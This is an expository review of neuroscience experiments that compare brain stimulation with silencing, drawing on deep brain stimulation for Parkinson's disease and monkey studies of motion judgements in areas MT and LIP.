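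In medicine, exciting a brain region can have much the same effect as destroying it. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant an electrode that sends electrical pulses into a small region, usually at more than 100 pulses per second. A common target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that the disease appears to make overactive. Destroying the nucleus relieves symptoms such as slow movement, and so does stimulating it. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of deep brain stimulation across spatiotemporal resolutions* (Neumann, Steiner and Milosevic, 2023) describes an early study of three patients in whom injections of lidocaine or muscimol into the nucleus quickly reversed the symptoms, and stimulation later had a similar effect in the same patients.

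Stimulation may work partly by blocking firing. Rapid pulses might keep the neurons' membranes at a voltage where they cannot fire, or make incoming fibres release an inhibitory transmitter. Recordings near the electrode have often shown reduced firing. But the subthalamic nucleus excites part of the globus pallidus, and in monkeys with parkinsonian symptoms, stimulating the nucleus increased firing there, when simply silencing it should have decreased firing. *Nonlinear dynamics and multiscale mechanisms of deep brain stimulation* (2026) points out that stimulation can silence cell bodies while activating the axons that enter and leave the region. A neuron can therefore appear silent in recordings near the electrode and still send a spike to its targets with every pulse.

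Another explanation is that stimulation overrides the neurons' normal firing patterns. The neurons may fire as much as before, but in time with the pulses instead of in response to their inputs. Researchers call this an informational lesion. Chiken and Nambu (2014), in *Disrupting neuronal transmission*, describe it as separating a region's inputs from its outputs, so that abnormal signals can no longer pass through. This would explain why stimulating a region has effects similar to destroying it, even if its neurons don't fire less.

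Two studies provide direct evidence of this loss of responsiveness. In *Deep Brain Stimulation Imposes Complex Informational Lesions*, Agnesi, Connolly and colleagues (2013) moved the joints of two monkeys while recording from neurons in the globus pallidus that normally respond to such movements. During stimulation, 12 of 16 neurons lost some or all of their response. In *Deep brain stimulation creates informational lesion through membrane depolarization in mouse hippocampus*, Lowet, Kondabolu and colleagues (2022) measured the voltage of single neurons with a fluorescent protein. One-second bursts of stimulation brought the neurons closer to firing and did not reduce their spike rate. Yet the neurons responded less to rhythmic input supplied with light, and those whose voltage had risen most tended to lose most of their response. The hippocampus is not a target for treating Parkinson's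 disease, so this experiment shows only that stimulation can work this way.

A third group of explanations concerns fibres that enter the stimulated region from elsewhere. A pulse in the subthalamic nucleus can start a spike in an axon from the motor cortex. The spike can travel backwards to the cell body and along the axon's side branches to regions far from the electrode. In mice, activating these cortical fibres with light relieved parkinsonian symptoms. *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (2026) found larger effects in patients whose stimulation reached more fibres from motor areas of the cortex, but it describes backward spikes as a speculative explanation.

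The clearest case for an effect through fibres comes from stimulating the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that connects the cortex with deeper structures. In *Unraveling the mechanisms of deep-brain stimulation of the internal capsule*, van den Boom, Elhazaz-Fernandez and colleagues (2023) stimulated it in mice with a mutation that makes them groom compulsively, for about 20% of the time compared with 5% in normal mice. Stimulation reduced the grooming. It excited some neurons in the cortex and striatum and inhibited others, in roughly equal numbers in most of the regions studied. The lasting changes disappeared under anaesthesia, so they depended on activity in the wider network and not only on spikes that the pulses triggered directly.

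### Three explanations tested in the same kind of mouse

Schor, Gonzalez Montalvo and colleagues (2022) tested all three explanations in *Therapeutic deep brain stimulation disrupts movement-related subthalamic nucleus activity in parkinsonian mice*. Electrical pulses interfere with electrical recordings, so they measured activity with a protein that fluoresces when calcium enters neurons, which happens when the neurons fire.

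Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus made the mice move faster. It also increased activity in both the nucleus and the region that carries much of its output, which is evidence against the idea that stimulation works by blocking firing. Levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, also made the mice move faster but greatly reduced activity in the output region. The same improvement in behaviour can therefore accompany opposite changes in that region's activity.

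The researchers removed the motor cortex on the affected side in 11 mice to test the role of cortical fibres, and stimulation still helped. However, the mice had at least ten days to recover from the operation, so other circuits may have taken over a role that the motor cortex plays in an intact brain.

The evidence for overridden patterns was stronger. Activity in the subthalamic nucleus normally rises when a mouse starts to move. The researchers tried 13 combinations of current, frequency and pulse length. The eight most effective combinations nearly eliminated this rise, while the other five left it in place.

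Schor and colleagues then separated the pattern from the overall rate. They gave subthalamic neurons a light-sensitive protein that researchers normally use for excitation, and shone either steady or pulsed light on them:

| Light | Average firing rate | Rise at the start of movement | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Lower | Unchanged | No significant improvement |
| Pulsed, 50 per second | Lower by a similar amount | Greatly reduced | Faster |

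A lower firing rate alone did not help the mice, while a disrupted firing pattern went with an improvement. The table also shows that calling the stimulation "excitation", based on the protein's usual effect, can be misleading. The same pulsed light increased firing in slices of brain tissue but reduced it on average in freely moving mice, where the neurons were still connected to the rest of the brain.

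It is unclear why losing this signal helps, since subthalamic activity also rises in healthy mice when they start to move. The firing data come from only 17 neurons in three mice. The calcium measurements are also uncertain, because the calcium signal is slow and can increase when neurons fire more synchronously, even if they don't fire more often.

That uncertainty matters because a later experiment found the opposite change in the same nucleus. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Differential synaptic depression mediates the therapeutic effect of deep brain stimulation* that high-frequency stimulation activates the incoming axons but inhibits the subthalamic neurons. With repeated pulses, the axons release less of both the excitatory transmitter glutamate and the inhibitory transmitter GABA, but glutamate release falls further, so the net effect is inhibition. On this account, the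 early idea that stimulation blocks firing was partly right about the cell bodies, although the block comes from their inputs.

The balance of inputs could also explain why stimulation has different effects in different places. According to Neumann and colleagues, one target in the thalamus receives mostly excitatory fibres. Stimulation first excites its neurons, then suppresses them as the synapses weaken. The internal globus pallidus receives mostly inhibitory fibres. Stimulation suppresses its neurons at first, but some firing returns within seconds as the inhibitory synapses weaken.

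The explanations may also describe different stages of one process. *Shared pathway-specific network mechanisms of dopamine and deep brain stimulation* (2025) compared recordings from several brain regions in patients. Stimulation and dopamine drugs changed local activity differently, but both reduced excessive synchrony between regions. Different local changes could therefore relieve symptoms through a similar effect on the wider network.

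### When excitation is a fair opposite

If high-frequency stimulation worked only by blocking neurons, we might expect low-frequency stimulation to have the opposite effect. *A Computational Model of Deep-Brain Stimulation for Acquired Dystonia in Children* (2018) reports that attempts to use low-frequency stimulation this way have been less successful than predicted. In dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, both high and low frequencies can help, though not always in the same patient. The label given to a manipulation therefore doesn't reliably indicate its effect, so experimenters need to record the target neurons and, if possible, the neurons they influence.

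Exciting neurons is closest to the opposite of silencing them when both change the firing rate by the same amount and keep it within the neurons' normal range. For a neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second, a fair comparison would be between 15 and 25, not between 0 and 100. Symmetrical effects require the response to be close to a straight line, which is more likely over such a small range.

When only one of the two manipulations has an effect, the neurons' baseline activity can help explain why. If excitation changes a behaviour but silencing does not, the neurons may have been inactive during the task, meaning that they can influence the behaviour but normally do not. The same may be true of the deception features in Llama. If silencing has an effect but excitation does not, the neurons may already have been close to their maximum activity, and exciting them when they are less active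 could reveal an effect.

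## Stimulating and silencing areas MT and LIP in monkeys

Neuroscientists have stimulated and silenced two areas of the monkey brain, the middle temporal area (MT) and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. In MT, damage impairs the judgement, and stimulation shifts it toward the direction of motion that the stimulated neurons normally respond to most. In LIP, by contrast, stimulation influenced the monkeys' choices, but a later study found that silencing the area had almost no effect on them.

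### The moving-dot task

The monkey looks at a fixed point while dots appear on a screen. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jump to random positions. The percentage that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets and gets a drink if it is correct.

More than 90% of MT neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Each responds to motion in a small region of the visual field, its receptive field, and fires most for one direction, its preferred direction. Neighbouring neurons usually share a preferred direction, so an electrode can excite a group of neurons that prefer the same direction.

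In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) checked whether these neurons carry enough information for the task. They imagined an observer who compares a neuron's spike count with that of a neuron preferring the opposite direction, then picks the preferred direction of the more active neuron. For 76% of the 60 neurons they recorded, this observer needed a coherence within a factor of two of what the monkey needed.

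An LIP neuron responds when a target appears at a particular place or when the monkey is about to look there. In *Motion perception*, Shadlen and Newsome (1996) began recording from these neurons during the motion task. When one of the two targets lies in a neuron's response field, the neuron's firing climbs gradually before the monkey chooses that target and falls before the monkey chooses the other. Stronger motion makes the firing change faster. Just before the eye movement, the firing reaches about the same level regardless of motion strength. This looks like a running total of evidence that ends the decision when it reaches a threshold.

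LIP activity also predicts choices better than MT activity does. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, measured this with choice probability. Among trials with identical motion, this is the chance that a neuron's spike count is higher on a random trial that ended in its favoured choice than on one that ended in the other. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity does not predict the choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone judging by recordings alone would have expected LIP to matter more.

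### Loss and stimulation agree in MT

In 1988, Newsome and Paré injected a toxin into a small part of MT on one side of the brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as much coherence as before to judge motion on the opposite side of its visual field. Its motion judgements on the same side as the injection did not change. It could also still see the orientation of a faint, stationary pattern in the affected region as well as before, so the damage had not made it blind or generally inattentive.

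As in other lesion studies, the deficit faded, in this case within a week of daily practice. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed all of MT on one side, and some of the deficit was permanent. Katz and colleagues later silenced part of MT with muscimol, the drug that Otchy and colleagues used in rats and birds. In six sessions, this reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. The monkeys viewed a patch of small drifting gratings instead of dots, and their performance recovered when the researchers moved the patch outside the part of the visual field affected by the silencing.

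Given these results, MT could still have only a permissive role. Newsome and colleagues considered the possibility that MT merely supplies constant, nonspecific input, as Nif does for birdsong, to another area that computes the direction of motion.

Stimulation provided a much stricter test. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome placed an electrode among MT neurons with the same preferred direction and passed a weak current through it on a random half of trials. If the brain uses these neurons' activity as evidence for their preferred direction, the monkey should choose that direction more often when the current is on. If the neurons only supply nonspecific input, there is no reason to expect this.

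Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys. At 29 of the 30, it shifted the monkey's choices towards the preferred direction of the neurons there. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, at least 29 of 30 would go in that direction in about one in 35 million experiments. In two examples, the current had the same effect as adding 7.7% and 20.1% coherence to the dots.

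The preferred direction and the target positions differed from site to site, so the current probably did not simply push the eyes one way. In one case, the preferred direction reversed as the electrode advanced, and stimulation at two sites only 250 micrometres apart biased the monkey in opposite directions, which a constant background input cannot explain.

Later experiments also measured how quickly monkeys chose and how often they declined to choose. In *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating MT made choices of the preferred direction faster and choices of the opposite direction slower. They conclude that the brain interprets MT activity as evidence for one direction and against the other. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015) reviews experiments in which monkeys could decline to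 answer and take a small, certain reward instead. Stimulation changed how often they declined in much the same way as real motion would have.

MT has more consistent evidence for a specific function than any other component discussed so far. Losing MT impairs one kind of judgement in one part of the visual field, and stimulating it shifts that judgement in a direction that researchers can predict from recordings.

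### Stimulating LIP

Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, stimulated 24 LIP sites in two monkeys that could answer whenever they were ready. One target lay in the response field of the stimulated neurons, while the dots and the other target lay outside it. The table expresses each effect as the coherence that would have changed the monkeys' behaviour by the same amount:

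| Effect of stimulation | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| More choices of the target in the response field | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Faster choices of that target | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Slower choices of the other target | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The effects were small but statistically significant in both monkeys. Stimulation never triggered an eye movement by itself. On control trials with a single target and no decision to make, it changed reaction times by less than 2 milliseconds on average, so a simple effect on eye movements cannot explain the results.

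Hanks and colleagues explain the small size with a model in which MT supplies evidence from moment to moment and LIP adds it up. For example, suppose the motion adds 1 to the total at each time step, and a decision ends when the total reaches 30, which takes 30 steps. Stimulating MT might add another 0.5 at every step, which amounts to 10 after 20 steps and ends the decision then. Stimulating LIP might instead add a fixed 5 to the total, however long the trial lasts, so the decision would end after 25 steps.

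When they fitted this model to monkey B's data, LIP stimulation moved the total 16.9% of the way to the threshold and barely changed the incoming evidence. In the same monkey, MT stimulation added evidence equivalent to 9.3% coherence without moving the starting point. A rough calculation from firing rates gave a similar result for LIP. The firing rates of LIP neurons typically rise by about 27 spikes per second during a decision, so an extra 5 spikes per second, the researchers' estimate for MT stimulation, would cover 18.5% of the distance.

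### Silencing LIP

Katz and colleagues injected muscimol into LIP in 21 sessions with two monkeys, at sites where they had recorded the gradual climb in firing. Each time, they used electrodes to confirm that the neurons had fallen silent. They placed one of the two targets in the affected part of the visual field, as in most recording studies.

Sensitivity to motion fell by only 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. The reported test statistic implies a plausible range from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 2%, compared with the 68.5% loss in MT. The monkeys' bias towards one target shifted by an average of only 0.4%, but that estimate is less precise, since its standard error works out at about 5% in the same units. The researchers compared sessions that were usually a day apart, whereas Hanks and colleagues mixed stimulated and normal trials within a session. The silencing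 experiment could therefore have missed a bias as small as the one that stimulation produced.

The drug did affect another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP 8.88% less often. The injections had therefore reached tissue that influences where monkeys look, even though they did not impair the motion judgements.

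### Why the motion judgements survived

Katz and colleagues favour the view that LIP reflects a decision that other areas compute. Its activity might come from feedback, or might develop during months of training without being needed for the task. Several other areas show similar activity during decisions. On this view, a choice probability of 0.70 shows only that LIP receives information about the choice.

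LIP might instead contribute to the decision while other neurons make up for its loss. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no change in performance within or across sessions. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, so that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to help, and performance still held up.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find that monkeys compensated for the deficits that silencing caused. They first mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey remembers a target, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had silenced. Two of their four monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol,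 and the fourth received a drug that acted on a receptor the researchers had introduced.

In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. The bias then faded and was almost gone by about 500 trials in most sessions. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. The silenced neurons stayed silent throughout, so the recovery must have come from other neurons, perhaps in spared parts of LIP, the opposite hemisphere or other areas.

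Compensation at this speed does not by itself explain the earlier null result. Sessions in Katz and colleagues' study had a median of 409 trials, so a bias that took 500 trials to fade should have shown up in their averages, at least in the early sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections spared enough relevant neurons to weaken the effect and speed up compensation. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the two injection volumes in the same monkeys and task.

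The bias is also only weak support for the idea that LIP adds up evidence, because silencing had no consistent effect on sensitivity and a monkey that neglected one side of space would show the same bias. Two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of a session, when their bias in the main task had faded. This suggests the compensation was specific to the main task, but it does not show what LIP had been contributing to that task.

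The third explanation is that Katz and colleagues' task did not require LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues note that its moving elements were easy to see, so the monkeys might have relied on a brief glimpse instead of adding up evidence over the whole second. Katz and colleagues found that silencing MT reduced the influence of motion roughly evenly across the trial, which suggests that the monkeys normally used motion from the whole trial. But a monkey that relied on a brief glimpse at a different time on each trial would produce the same average. Two sessions with the classic dots also showed no deficit after silencing LIP, though two sessions could easily miss a small effect.

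Experiments with other tasks support the idea that LIP's importance depends on what the monkey has to do. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) reports that silencing LIP does not delay eye movements to remembered targets but does slow a search that monkeys perform without moving their eyes. According to *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018), earlier studies also found that when either choice is acceptable, monkeys less often choose targets on the side opposite the silenced LIP.

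The position of the stimulus may also matter. Katz and colleagues put a target, rather than the motion, in the silenced part of the visual field, and suggested that putting the motion there might reveal more. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) describes inactivation experiments by David Freedman and colleagues, which indicated that LIP helps evaluate the stimulus as well as prepare a response. LIP could therefore be necessary for some judgements about motion but not for the one researchers have studied most.

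### Compensation for losses in MT

Even in MT, a null result can be misleading. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) used light on a random half of trials to suppress small groups of MT neurons with the same preferred direction. This is close to the reverse of microstimulation, and it should make monkeys choose the preferred direction less often.

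Suppressing the neurons with light shifted choices against their preferred direction, but only under some conditions. When the light reduced activity by more than 45%, the shift was equivalent to 2.1% coherence. The monkeys' confidence, measured by how often they took a small, certain reward, changed in a matching way. The shift was smaller than the 7.7% and 20.1% shifts in the microstimulation examples, but the effects of exciting and suppressing neurons also depend on how active the neurons already are.

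In the ten longest sessions, the shift fell from 3.5% in the first 500 trials to 0.7% afterwards, although the light suppressed the neurons at least as strongly in the later trials. An experimenter who averaged over whole sessions would usually have found no reliable effect, despite the other evidence that MT matters for this task.

The effect also depended on trial length. Within the first 500 trials, the shift was 4.7% when the dots and light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds and 0.6% when they lasted longer. Short and long trials came in random order, so the monkeys could not have prepared for one or the other, and the light suppressed early activity equally in both. The statistical evidence for this difference was marginal for the monkeys' choices but stronger for their confidence.

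Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later areas may detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and rely on other neurons for evidence instead. At first this switch would happen only after a few hundred milliseconds, but eventually it would happen from the start of each trial. If so, a brain can compensate within a single decision, much as a language model does in self-repair. The compensation is less likely to come from learning from lost rewards, because the monkeys earned about 4% more rewards on trials with the light than without it.

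Microstimulation had a stable effect throughout the session in one of the same monkeys. This may be because other MT neurons can replace missing evidence, while the brain has no way to tell that added evidence is false. The difference could also come from the techniques, since the experiments suppressed neurons with light and excited them with electrical current. The compensation probably has limits. When Katz and colleagues silenced a much larger part of MT, leaving fewer neurons to take over, sensitivity fell by more than two-thirds.

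### Where the current acts

An electric current also excites neurons beyond the tip of the electrode. Newsome and colleagues chose a current that, according to earlier work, directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres. Later studies found that the activated cells are scattered rather than grouped in a compact ball. Bari, Ollerenshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral and Electrophysiological Effects of Cortical Microstimulation Parameters*, explain that the usual symmetrical pulses activate passing axons more readily than nearby cell bodies, and these axons may belong to neurons some distance away.

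The shape of the pulse may change this balance. Bari and colleagues trained rats to lick when they detected a single pulse in the cortex. The rats needed more charge to detect pulses with a long, weak first phase than symmetrical ones, and cortical activity in anaesthetised rats showed the same difference. This fits models in which the asymmetrical pulses favour cell bodies. Activity can also spread through synapses. Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2018), in *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex*, found that even one pulse produced activity across a few millimetres of rat cortex.

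A spread of that size in MT would cover many groups of neurons with different preferred directions. The opposite biases at sites 250 micrometres apart show that the effect on behaviour was much more selective. Newsome and colleagues suggest that connections within MT may link neurons with the same preferred direction, as connections in primary visual cortex do for orientation, so that the current spreads mainly among those neurons. When they stimulated sites representing a different part of the visual field from the dots, the effect largely disappeared.

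The location of the effect is less certain in LIP. A spike that starts in LIP can travel forwards to other eye-movement areas, such as the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which would still be an effect of LIP's output. But the current may also send spikes backwards along incoming axons, as in deep brain stimulation, and so change the monkey's choice even if LIP's own neurons contributed nothing. Hanks and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and Katz and colleagues use this possibility to reconcile the earlier result with theirs.

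Muscimol, by contrast, silences cell bodies but spares passing axons. The two LIP experiments therefore affected partly different sets of neurons, so their results can conflict even if both are correct.

### Why the direction of the change matters

If stimulation changes behaviour, the current affected something the behaviour depends on. The change is stronger evidence about function when the researchers predicted which way the behaviour would change. General disruption might make a monkey less accurate, but there is no reason to expect it to bias the monkey's choices towards upward motion at one site and downward motion at the next.

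*Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* (2021) reports that stimulating some sites in a region of monkey cortex that contains neurons selective for glossy surfaces changed the monkeys' judgements of gloss. These sites did not precisely match the sites where the researchers had recorded the gloss-selective neurons, so the change alone does not show that those neurons support the judgement.

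Correctly predicting the direction of an effect supports a hypothesis only if rival explanations predict something different. In MT, the preferred direction of motion varied independently of where the monkey had to look. In LIP, stimulation was expected to bias choices toward the target in the response field, and silencing to bias them away from it. Experiments have found both effects, but they would also be expected if LIP directed attention to that target or made looking at it more attractive. Hanks and colleagues accept that these accounts overlap and suggest that LIP may represent how important each location is, both for attention and for eye movements.

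The task in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) separates these possibilities and could make the prediction more specific. Monkeys first look at a neutral target to signal that they have decided, then later look at one of two other targets to report the direction. An experimenter could stimulate the LIP neurons that represent the neutral target. If these neurons help to end the decision, the first eye movement should come sooner, with no bias towards either direction in the later report. A preference for one of the two answer targets could not produce that result.
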